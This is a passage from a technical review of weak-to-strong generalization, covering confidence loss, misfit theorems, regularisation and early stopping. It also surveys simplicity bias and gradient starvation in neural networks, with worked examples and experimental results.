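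Burns and colleagues had less success with filtering. They kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once their accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. They also tried adding random noise to the weak labels. The students then imitated the teacher less closely, especially early in training, but didn't become more accurate. That makes sense, because random noise doesn't correct the teacher's systematic errors.

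### The confidence loss

The confidence loss leaves the weak labels in place and lets the student overrule some of them. For each example, Burns and colleagues replaced the weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's thresholded prediction

The weak label is the teacher's probability that the answer is "positive". The thresholded prediction is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The weight on the thresholded prediction is α, so at α = 0 the student is trained only on weak labels.

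Suppose the teacher gives a review a 0.3 chance of being positive and the student gives it 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's thresholded prediction is 1. If α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on the teacher's prediction alone would pull the student down towards 0.3, but training on this target pushes it up slightly.

The same rule can reinforce the student's own mistakes. If the teacher correctly scores a positive review at 0.9 and the student scores it at 0.4, the thresholded prediction is 0 and the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225. The method therefore helps only if the student is right more often than the teacher in cases where its prediction overrides the teacher's label.

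Burns and colleagues used two safeguards. They started α at 0 and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This gives the student time to learn from the weak labels before its own predictions count for much. They also reset the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions counted as positive. Without this, a student could drift towards confidently giving every example the same answer. Resetting the threshold usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few cases. It requires knowing roughly how common each answer is, and is practical only when there are few possible answers.

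The confidence loss raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap between teacher and student was widest. On many datasets, students recovered almost the entire performance gap. The method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it sometimes hurt performance on datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

There is good evidence that the confidence loss worked by reducing imitation. Students agreed with their teachers less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, students trained only on their teacher's answers matched the correct answers more often than the teacher's. Overfitting also fell. For large gaps between teacher and student, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones gained about 15 points of PGR under plain training but only about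 5 with the confidence loss.

It was much less effective when the prompt included the teacher's answer. Mean PGR was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

Tests on smaller models have found at most a small benefit. In EleutherAI's experiments, the method had an advantage on 16 of 21 datasets, but one statistical test gave p = .135, so a result at least this favourable would occur about 13.5% of the time if the method had no average effect. A second test gave p = .079. EleutherAI estimates that its models fall in a range where the method also made little difference in OpenAI's experiments, so the two results don't conflict.

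*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) also reports a slight improvement, using GPT-2 models, harmlessness data and a lower α of 0.2. Neither replication tests a gap as wide as the one used to obtain the 0.8 figure.

### The salience hypothesis

Burns and colleagues suggest that students learn the truth before the teacher's errors because the truth is more salient to them. A concept is salient to a model if the model already represents it prominently, so a little training is enough to bring it out. Weak labels are compatible with at least two concepts, "the correct answer" and "the answer the teacher would give". The second fits the labels better, but a large pretrained model is more likely to already represent the first.

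EleutherAI compares this to Bayesian reasoning. The student starts with a strong prior in favour of the correct answer, and the weak labels are evidence for the teacher's habits. The prior has more influence early in training, but with enough data the evidence outweighs it. This would explain why accuracy rises and then falls, and why writing the teacher's answer into the prompt was so damaging, since that made the answer highly salient.

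Some of the copying apparently happens late in the network, where the student turns its internal representation into an answer. The main evidence is the probe experiment described earlier, in which fine-tuning on weak labels raised a linear probe's accuracy from 72% to 78%, closing 6 of the 10 points between probing the pretrained model and fine-tuning it on correct labels. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers, so the student's activations held more information about the correct answers than its answers used. Burns and colleagues mention a similar finding about models trained on biased labels, whose answers were very biased although their activations still represented the intended concept well. They propose first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept easier to read, then extracting it with a simple probe.

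The experiment only partly supports the hypothesis. The probe needed correct labels, so it shows that the information is present but not how a supervisor without those labels could extract it. Burns and colleagues also didn't compare the result with a model fine-tuned on the same questions with meaningless labels. Some of the improvement might come from training on that kind of text, since training without labels improved their reward-modelling students.

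A bigger problem is that salience has no agreed definition, and Burns and colleagues list how to define it as an open question. Until researchers can measure salience before training, they can too easily call a concept salient just because the student learned it.

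## Can a student beat its teacher without using harder features?

A student can beat its teacher without using harder features, at least in mathematical models. It can become more accurate just by failing to copy some of the teacher's errors, even if it has no information about the task that the teacher lacks. This can happen because the student cannot represent an error, because a penalty or early stopping shrinks the error, or because training on many weak labels averages it out.

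Most of the results below concern linear models, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features. This is much simpler than fine-tuning a whole language model, but it describes training a linear probe on a frozen language model.

### Errors the student can't represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks where the answer is a number. They measure error by the mean squared difference between predictions and correct values. They call the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's the misfit, and they prove that, under certain assumptions,

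student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

So the worse the student fits its weak labels, the more it improves on its teacher.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two inputs and the correct value for both is 0, so the truth is the point (0, 0). The teacher predicts 3 and 4, so it is at (3, 4). The student can predict any number for the first input but always predicts 0 for the second, so every possible student lies on the horizontal axis. Training on weak labels moves the student to the point on that axis nearest the teacher, which is (3, 0).

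The squared distances, summed over the two inputs, are:

- teacher to truth: 3² + 4² = 25
- student to teacher (the misfit): 4² = 16
- student to truth: 3² = 9

The student's error is 25 − 16 = 9. The student never identified which label was wrong. It copied the teacher's first mistake in full and avoided the second only because it was unable to make it.

The general proof uses the same geometry. Write f for the truth, g for the teacher and s for the student, and let ⟨a, b⟩ be the average of a × b over all inputs. Splitting the teacher's error at s gives

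‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩

The result follows if the last term is never negative. To show this, move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth. The new point is still a possible student, and it can't be closer to the teacher than s, because s was the closest. Expanding the squared distance from the teacher to the new point gives

2t⟨g − s, s − f⟩ + t²‖f − s‖² ≥ 0

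Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves ⟨g − s, s − f⟩ ≥ 0, as required.

The proof relies on four assumptions:

- **Squared error.** The Pythagorean argument above is specific to squared distances.
- **A convex set of students.** Any weighted average of two possible students must also be a possible student. This holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer. Without it the result can fail badly. If the only possible students were (0, 0) and (5, 5), training would choose (5, 5), which is nearer the teacher but has an error of 50.
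- **A student that can represent the truth.** If the truth were (3, 3) and the students still lay on the horizontal axis, the teacher's error would be 1 and the student's 9.
- **Perfect training on unlimited weak labels.** The student must be the best possible fit to the teacher over all inputs.

There is no assumption about the teacher, which can be wrong in any way. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version that relaxes the last two assumptions. It adds error terms that shrink to zero as the best possible student approaches the truth and the number of weak labels grows.

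They tested the result on artificial data, with a two-layer network as the teacher and an eight-layer network as the student, and the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. They also used the result to choose between teachers. The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, so they suggest keeping the student for which this difference is smallest. Computing the difference requires some correct labels, because they are needed to measure the teacher's error.

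### From numbers to categories

Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, where models output probabilities and squared error isn't the usual measure. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and underlies the standard training objective for classifiers.

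Mulgund and Pabbaraju also relax the convexity assumption. A linear classifier turns a weighted sum into a probability, and a set of such classifiers usually isn't convex because the average of two usually isn't another one. Their version lets the student average the probabilities of k classifiers, and the theorem then holds up to an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. They still assume that the student can represent the true function.

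Their result requires an unusual training objective. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and they minimise it in the opposite direction from standard training. If the teacher gives an answer 99% probability and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is about 0.64 in the standard direction and about 1.61 in the reversed one. The reversed objective therefore penalises the student more for being unsure when the teacher is confident.

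Mulgund and Pabbaraju tried this with k = 100, using GPT-2 to teach larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets and AlexNet to teach DINO models on images. The student's loss was always lower than the teacher's, and larger students had more misfit and more gain. The theorem implies that the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term, but it was consistently smaller. This seems to be mostly because the third assumption didn't hold, since even strong models trained on correct labels had a noticeable test loss. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the correct labels with the predictions of the best strong model, so that the assumption held, gain and misfit matched much more closely.

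So misfit is a useful guide to the gain but tends to overstate it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because it concerns loss.

In this theory, a hard feature alone produces no gain. Suppose the teacher uses only an easy feature and a linear student can use both an easy and a hard one. The student can reproduce the teacher exactly by giving the hard feature a weight of zero. With unlimited weak labels, that is the best fit, so misfit and gain are both zero. The student benefits from being unable to represent the teacher's errors, not from having extra features.

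### Shared feature directions

In practice, a teacher also makes errors because it has seen too few correct labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* analyses this case, assuming that the teacher and the student can both represent the task almost perfectly. This means there are essentially no hard features, and the teacher is wrong only because it has fitted some of the noise in its training data.

Each model uses a limited number of feature directions, meaning independent patterns in its activations that a linear layer can read. Some of the teacher's directions are also available to the student. The paper shows that the student's error is, up to constant factors,

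d_shared / n + ((d_teacher − d_shared) / n) × (d_student / N)

Here d_teacher and d_student are the numbers of directions each model uses, d_shared measures how many they have in common, n is the number of correct labels the teacher trained on, and N is the number of weak labels. The formula leaves out the variance of the label noise, which multiplies the whole expression.

The first term is the teacher's error along shared directions. The student can predict this error, so it copies it however many weak labels it gets. The second term is the teacher's error along all its other directions. The student has no feature that predicts this error, so the error averages out like the random mistakes in the restaurant reviews.

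Suppose the teacher uses 100 directions and the student 50, with 20 shared, and there are 1,000 correct labels and 5,000 weak ones. The teacher's error is about 100/1,000 = 0.1. The student's is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0208, almost all of it inherited along shared directions. The same strong model trained directly on the 1,000 correct labels would do worse than the student, with an error of about 50/1,000 = 0.05. The student's error is lower when the two models share fewer directions, but they can't differ completely, since both must be able to represent the answer.

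*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) also explains the gain by comparing the two models' representations. In Oliveira and Paquette's summary, the important directions are those that the teacher captures poorly and the student represents well. These are much closer to hard features. Two theories can therefore both attribute the gain to differences between the models but conflict on whether the student has knowledge the teacher lacks.

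### Choosing a teacher by what the student inherits

The most accurate teacher doesn't always produce the best student. A teacher at (4, 3) is exactly as accurate as the earlier example's teacher at (3, 4), but its student ends up at (4, 0), with an error of 16 instead of 9. A teacher at (1, 6) is less accurate than either, with an error of 37, but its student has an error of only 1.

Li and Cai give an exact formula for students of this kind, which need not be able to represent the truth:

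gain = the teacher's error that the student can't represent − the part of the truth that the student can't represent

Suppose the truth in the example is (0, 1) and the teacher is again at (3, 4). The teacher's error is 9 + 9 = 18. The student, at (3, 0), has an error of 9 + 1 = 10. It avoids the teacher's error of 9 in the second coordinate but has an error of 1 there because it can't represent the truth, so the gain is 8. When the student can represent the truth exactly, this last error is zero and the formula reduces to the misfit result.

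A large gain doesn't make a teacher a good choice either. With the truth back at (0, 0), a teacher at (5, 12) produces a gain of 144 and a student error of 25, while one at (1, 1) produces a gain of 1 and a student error of 1.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data, however much there is, can't always settle the choice. They construct two situations in which the inputs, two teachers' predictions and the resulting students are all identical, and only the unseen correct answers differ. Training on the first teacher gives a gain of 3 in one situation and −1 in the other, and the best way to weight the two teachers changes too.

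A few correct labels can fix this. The number needed to weight the teachers well depends on how many independent ways the candidate students differ, not on the size of the student, and is therefore encouraging for anyone with several weak supervisors and a small budget for expert labels. There are always fewer of these independent differences than teachers. However, the proofs assume squared error and a student that responds linearly to its labels, and all the experiments use artificial data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when they had structure. Nobody has yet shown how large this difference is for real language models.

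### Correcting a teacher that fits noise

A student can also improve on its teacher even when it is able to copy the teacher's errors perfectly. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani) studies ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is too small, the model fits noise, and if it is too large, the weights shrink so far that the model misses real patterns.

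A student can beat its teacher by shrinking the teacher's weights, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the true weight varies from task to task around zero with a variance of 1, and the teacher's estimate adds noise that also has a variance of 1. The teacher's mean squared error is 1. A student that halves the teacher's weight misses half of the true weight, which adds 0.25 to its mean squared error, and keeps half of the noise, which adds another 0.25. Its error is 0.5, even though it has no information about the task beyond the teacher's estimate.

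In Moniri and Hassani's model, both teacher and student use ridge regression on the same features, and the student trains on fresh inputs labelled by the teacher. The best penalty for the teacher is the noise variance times the number of features divided by the number of training examples. With 500 features, 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, this is 0.5. Moniri and Hassani prove that the outcome depends on how the teacher's actual penalty compares with this value:

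- If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, the student can never outperform it.
- If the teacher's penalty is too small and the student has more examples than features, any sufficiently small penalty makes the student better than the teacher.
- If the teacher's penalty is too small and the student has fewer examples than features, the student already loses some of what the teacher knew. It can win only with a penalty inside a certain range, and in some cases no penalty works.

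This kind of gain is real but not very impressive, since tuning the teacher properly would remove it. Moniri and Hassani find that a student can outperform even a perfectly tuned teacher when the student's penalty is light on the features that matter for the task and heavy on the others. They suggest that a suitable architecture or better pretraining could give a real model this advantage.

### Stopping before the errors arrive

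Early stopping works much like a penalty. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that early stopping can produce weak-to-strong generalisation in networks with no pretraining. The networks have two layers. The first is random, and training adjusts only the second. The student's only advantage is that it has many more neurons.

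The teacher in this model trains perfectly on unlimited correct data, so its errors come entirely from having too few neurons. The student trains on the teacher's predictions, and after time t it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in them, where ψ is the speed at which it learns that pattern. Suppose the true answer is a pattern with speed 1 and the teacher's errors lie in patterns with speed 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the true pattern and only 4.9% of the errors. If training continued forever, it would learn both completely and become a copy of its teacher.

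Medvedev and colleagues prove a limit on how much the student can improve on its teacher. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can't be of a lower order than the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of about 0.01 at best. Oliveira and Paquette find that a well-chosen stopping time reaches this limit, up to constant factors, when all the patterns in the target have the same speed. For the usual type of neuron, their result relies on an approximation that their simulations support but they haven't proved. When the target mixes fast and slow patterns, no single stopping time suits them all, and the improvement can be smaller.

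The formula also shows that early stopping can't teach the student a pattern that is entirely missing from the teacher's predictions, however many neurons the student has. The student only ever learns a fraction of what is in those predictions, so in this model it refines what the teacher has already partly learned.

### A student no stronger than its teacher

Zeinalpour and Najafi study a student with none of the advantages discussed so far. The student and teacher are both linear models with the same features and training rule, and training uses no penalty or early stopping. The student can still outperform its teacher, but only if it doesn't get too many weak labels.

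If the student has at least as many labels as features, the only way to fit every label is to copy the teacher. With fewer labels, many solutions fit, and the training rule selects the one with the smallest weights. This solution keeps only part of what the teacher learned, and it tends to keep more along features that vary a lot between inputs. If the teacher's knowledge lies mostly in those features and its errors mostly in the others, the student beats the teacher.

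The features therefore have to vary by different amounts. If they all vary equally, the student keeps the same share of the teacher's knowledge as of its error, and can't improve on any teacher that does better than always predicting zero.

One set of simulations used 400 features and a teacher trained on 200 noisy examples. In one case, the student began to outperform its teacher at around 17 weak labels. In another, where the labels were noisier and the variance fell more steeply across features, the student did better than its teacher with one or two labels, worse with three to about 29, and better again with more.

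With fewer examples than features and no penalty, this teacher fits the noise in its data exactly, so the student is again partly correcting for the teacher's lack of regularisation. Moniri and Hassani treat the information a student loses by having few examples as harmful, which is compatible with this result because their features all have the same variance.

A student sometimes needs more capacity than its teacher to beat it. In a second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi give the teacher and student separate sets of random features, and the student can beat the teacher only if it has more features.

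### Learning from labels that look random

The most extreme result involves a teacher that is barely better than guessing. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a yes-or-no task in which the student can represent its teacher perfectly and fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, while the student's approaches either 50% or 100%, depending on how fast the number of weak labels grows relative to the size of the teacher's training set.

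The student's success depends on benign overfitting, in which a model fits wrong labels without much harm to its predictions on new inputs. The teacher's labels depend mostly on a huge number of irrelevant features and only very slightly on the one that determines the correct answer. That feature stands out more in the student's representation, and with enough weak labels the student learns its slight effect on them. The student fits the rest of the variation in the labels with small weights spread across the many other features, which barely change its predictions on new inputs.

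In some versions of this setup, the strong model would also do no better than guessing if it were trained directly on the teacher's few correct labels. It does better with the weak labels because there are so many of them, even though each one contains almost no information.

Both models contain the true feature, so it isn't strictly a hard feature, although the student's representation emphasises it more. The theorem describes what happens as the data grows without limit, under precise assumptions about how strongly each feature varies. It doesn't predict how many labels a real model would need, and the teachers in actual experiments are far better than random.

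### How to tell these explanations apart

These mechanisms and the use of hard features could all operate in the same experiment, and some existing evidence doesn't distinguish between them. For example, students gain more when their mistakes differ from the teacher's, but this would happen whether the student had knowledge its teacher lacked or just shared fewer feature directions with it.

A useful control would be to train a fresh copy of the teacher's pretrained model on the teacher's weak labels. The two models are the same, so no feature is hard for this pair, and any gain must come from regularisation or noise removal. If a larger student gained no more than this copy, there would be little reason to attribute its gain to hard features. If it gained much more, hard features would be a plausible explanation, though the larger model's different feature directions could also be responsible.

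Another test would be to improve the teacher without giving it new features. Experimenters could train it on additional correct labels, tune its penalty, or average several teachers trained on different samples. If the student mainly removes noise, its advantage should shrink towards zero as the teacher's noise disappears, but much of the advantage should remain if the student uses a feature that the teacher can't.

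Which mistakes the student corrects also matters. Noise removal should help wherever the teacher is erratic, including on reviews that contain only an easy feature, like "Terrible food". Hard features should help mainly where the easy feature is missing or misleading, as in the ironic review about the soup.

An account based on hard features must explain how the student learns them from weak labels. It might rely on expansion, a condition on how well-labelled inputs are connected to badly labelled ones, or on hard features already learned in pretraining, as in a third model by Moniri and Hassani. The most direct test would replace training points that contain both easy and hard features with points that contain only easy ones, while keeping the number of labels and their accuracy the same. This should remove most of the student's gain if it learns the hard feature from the points that contain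 both, but make little difference if it is only filtering out noise.

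## Why do neural networks prefer simple features?

Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones. When a simple feature is enough to fit the training data, a network may hardly use the complex ones, even if they predict the label just as well. Researchers call this simplicity bias. It affects students trained by weak teachers, but weak teachers don't cause it, because it also occurs in ordinary training with correct labels.

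*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) uses the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that looks only at colour is nearly always right, but it mistakes polar bears for swans. Shape is more reliable but takes a more complicated rule to recognise, so a network with simplicity bias may rely on colour instead.

Whether a feature is simple depends on the rule that a model has to compute, whereas easy and hard are defined relative to a pair of models. Simplicity and easiness often go together, since a weak model can usually compute only simple rules.

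### Three measures of simplicity

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a perfect classifier needs to separate the classes, where fewer pieces means a simpler feature. Suppose the input is a single number, with positive examples to the right of zero and negative ones to the left. One cut separates them, so the feature has one linear piece. In what they call a five-slab feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the line, so separating them takes four cuts. This measure is exact, but it's only practical for artificial data in which the bands are known.

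Another measure is frequency, or how rapidly the correct answer changes as the input changes. The five-slab feature has a higher frequency than the linear one because it flips four times over a range where the linear one flips once. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman et al., 2019) found that networks learn low-frequency functions first. Frequency applies naturally to numbers and images, but it's less clear what it would mean for irony in a restaurant review.

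Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a rule. It applies to any kind of feature, but nobody can compute the shortest possible description in general, so researchers have to estimate it.

All three measures rank the linear feature as simpler than the five-slab one, but they can disagree. For example, the rule "positive if the sum of these four binary inputs is odd" fits on one line, but it has a very high frequency because the answer flips whenever any one input changes. Networks learn this rule slowly. A short description in English is therefore a poor guide to what is simple for a network, and a useful estimate of description length has to account for the learner.

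### Networks that ignored a perfect feature

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. In one, every example had 50 coordinates, one a linear feature and the other 49 five-slab features, and each predicted the label perfectly on its own. They then rotated the data at random, so that no single input coordinate corresponded to a feature.

To find out which features a trained network used, they ran a randomisation test, shuffling one feature's values across the test examples while leaving the labels and the other features in place. Shuffling keeps the feature's usual range of values but breaks its connection to the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depends entirely on that feature. If accuracy doesn't change, the network appears not to use it.

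A network that uses two redundant features might still answer correctly, but with less confidence, after shuffling makes one of them uninformative, so accuracy alone could be misleading. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the network's raw output scores before and after shuffling.

Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex coordinates at once left the predictions the same and barely changed the scores. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. In another dataset, the simplest coordinate had five slabs and the rest had seven, and networks relied only on the five-slab coordinate. So networks can show this bias even without a linear feature, as long as one feature is simpler than the others.

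The networks could learn the complex features. When the simplest coordinate was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the others. But even when the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the simple one.

Shah and colleagues then made a version with images, known as MNIST-CIFAR. Each image has a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on top and a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset below. In one class, a zero always appears with a car, and in the other, a one always appears with a truck.

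Four standard image networks, trained on 50,000 of these images, all classified the test images perfectly but ignored the photographs. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, while shuffling the digits completely mixed up the scores. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks using the photographs alone.

In these experiments, the network could ignore the complex feature without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. Another experiment changed this by making the simple coordinate noisy. For 10% of the examples, its value was unrelated to the label. A classifier using it alone could get half of those right by guessing, for an accuracy of 95%. The other coordinates were seven-slab features that still predicted the label perfectly.

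Six fully connected networks all relied on the noisy coordinate and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not fix this. The same kinds of network reached 100% when trained without that coordinate. The networks trained with it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data. The noisy coordinate can account for only about 95%, so these networks had apparently memorised most of the remaining examples instead of learning the rule that explained all of them.

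Common remedies did little to reduce the bias on these datasets. Dropout, a penalty on large weights, and adversarial training (training a network on inputs altered to fool it) all left it in place. Combining several networks didn't help much either, because they all ignored the same features.

These results show that the bias can be total, but not how often this happens. Shah and colleagues designed the data to contain one feature that was clearly the simplest and was sufficient, or nearly sufficient, on its own, and they only conjecture that the results extend to other datasets. Real photographs of swans and bears contain many partly reliable features, and a network may use several.

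### Gradient starvation

The leading explanation is that learning one feature early removes the pressure to learn others. During training, each example produces a push on the network's weights, called the gradient, that would reduce the error on that example. The strength of this push depends on one minus the probability the network gives to the example's label, as in Oh and colleagues' analysis.

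Suppose every bad review in a training set contains both the word "terrible" and an ironic passage:

1. At the start, the network gives each correct label a probability of 0.5. Each review pushes with a strength of 0.5, and both features receive part of that push.
2. The network learns the word faster, because detecting it takes only a small change to the weights.
3. Once the word alone has raised the probability to 0.99, each review pushes with a strength of only 0.01.
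4. The weights that would detect irony now receive a push one-fiftieth as strong as at the start, and it keeps shrinking as the network becomes more confident.

Irony still appears in the data and predicts the label. But the network already classifies these reviews correctly, so training on them no longer changes it much.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for a slightly different case, in which common features slow down the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength, and illustrated it with two classes of points on a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap, so that horizontal position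 alone could separate the classes. The network then ignored vertical position, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curve.

The paper also proves a result for two features. Write s₁ for the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* for the network's response to the weaker one at the end of training. Then

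dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Making the strong feature stronger reduces how much the trained network responds to the weak one. The proof requires the two features to occur in the same examples. If they occurred in separate examples, the network would learn them independently.

The theorem covers only very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights, trained on data with two classes and a small overlap between the features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that its conditions are hard to interpret. The conditions are indeed difficult to check for a real dataset, but the basic mechanism is easy to follow without the theorem.

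If overconfidence causes starvation, discouraging it should help. *Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores. The network then can't keep raising its confidence through the strong feature alone, so the training examples continue to help it learn the weak one. In the example with points on a plane, this restored the curved boundary.

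Gradient starvation isn't always harmful. If new data contains the same dominant feature, ignoring the weaker ones can prevent overfitting. Starvation also can't fully explain why networks prefer simple features. In Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, the simple coordinate left 10% of examples unexplained, so these continued to produce strong gradients. The networks memorised these examples instead of learning the complex feature, which shows that a strong gradient doesn't guarantee a network will learn it.

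### What is proved for one hidden layer

The strongest theorems concern networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues analyse data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, but its weights on the slab coordinate have barely changed from their random starting values. The weights on the linear coordinate are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of coordinates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that factor is about 100 for 10,000 coordinates. The result holds even if the classes are much further apart along the slab coordinate than along the linear one.

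This describes the network after a short period of training, so it leaves open whether the complex feature would catch up later. Morwani and colleagues address the end of training, for infinitely wide networks. They assume that the coordinates are independent of one another within each class, that a single cut separates the classes widely along one coordinate, x₁, and that no single cut does so along any other. If training converges, and some technical conditions hold, the final network's output is proportional to

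max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁)

where γ is the distance from zero to the nearest examples along x₁. No other coordinate appears, however many there are and however well they predict the label.

This suggests another reason for simplicity bias, because networks of this kind converge to the solution with the largest safety margin in their output for a given total size of weights. Under these assumptions, that margin is largest when all the weight is on the linear coordinate. Unlike starvation, which explains why a network would be slow to learn a complex feature, this result explains why it might end up without one even after unlimited training.

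Both theorems require classes that a straight cut can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop that requirement for networks that start with very small weights. They prove that, early in training, the neurons that matter line up in a few directions. The data determines these directions, and adding neurons doesn't create more of them. They also show that the network keeps only these directions to the end of training for one symmetrical arrangement of four clusters. This result relies on an assumption about a four-neuron network, which they support with experiments but don't fully prove.

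Comparable theorems for deep networks don't exist yet, but Morwani and colleagues observed the same pattern on real images, including photographs of land birds and water birds. Their trained networks depended on a few directions in the input, although the remaining directions held enough information to train another accurate classifier.

### Complex features that are present but little used

A network may represent a feature internally without using it in its answers. The randomisation test can't detect this because it measures only the output. The distinction matters because a developer can recover an unused feature with far less effort than it would take to teach the network a new one.

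*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows that a complex feature can leave only a small trace in a network's learned representations. The researchers trained a four-layer network on 32 binary inputs to output two features at once. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. By the end of training, the network predicted both perfectly on new examples.

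The easy feature explained far more of the variation in the network's last hidden layer than the hard feature did. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature, so anyone looking at the plot would have missed the hard one.

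Part of the gap came from the order in which the network learned the features. When Lampinen and colleagues taught it the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The gap disappeared only when they also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, since a network can compute a complex feature through many intermediate steps.

This is a reason not to conclude that a faint feature is absent or unimportant. It doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, however, because Lampinen and colleagues required their network to output both features, while a network trained on MNIST-CIFAR doesn't have to identify what is in the photograph.

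Last-layer retraining is a more direct test of whether a network has learned a feature that it doesn't use. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with networks that relied on misleading features, such as the background behind a bird. They refitted only the last layer, using a small set of examples in which the background didn't predict the label. This matched or beat much more elaborate methods on standard tests. The networks must therefore have represented the birds themselves fairly well but given them too little weight in the final answer.

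Results on MNIST-CIFAR are less hopeful. Tsoy and Konstantinov used a ten-class version in which each digit always appeared with the same category of photograph. After training a network from scratch, they fitted a linear classifier to its last-layer activations, using images in which digits and photographs no longer matched. The classifier identified the photograph's category with at most about 45% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. A linear classifier on the same activations identified the digit with about 99% accuracy.

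So the network represented some information about the photographs, but much less than it could have learned. Some of that information may have come from its random starting weights. In one version of the test, accuracy fell by about eight points between epochs 64 and 256, which suggests that long training can erase some of the information.

The different outcomes probably result from differences in training data. The bird networks were usually pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, and a few of their training images showed water birds on land or land birds on water. In MNIST-CIFAR, the network is trained from scratch and the digit always indicates the correct label.

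*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) presents a method that makes a small network use the photographs in the original two-class dataset. The method trains a network repeatedly from scratch. After each round, it finds the three input directions that each layer's weights use most strongly and blocks them in all later rounds. It does not require information about which half of the image contains the photograph.

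To see what each network had learned, Yunis replaced either the digit half or the photograph half of each test image with the same half of an image from the other class. In early rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the photographs changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 60% of images. The first networks detected whole digits, later ones detected finer and finer curves, and networks used the photographs only when little of the digits remained.

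The change also raised error on ordinary test images as the networks lost access to the digits. It gives little evidence about whether the first network already represented the photographs. Linear probes on the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% in later ones, but the later figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points. Yunis's result is closer to Shah and colleagues' finding that networks learn the complex features once the simple one is gone.

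The method also failed to scale to larger image networks. Yunis measured how well features from groups of these networks transferred to a related task. Groups trained with the method scored 30.4%, and groups that differed only in their random starting weights scored 29.8%. Yunis suspects the larger networks were rediscovering the same features in a rearranged form.

### Paying for complexity in bits

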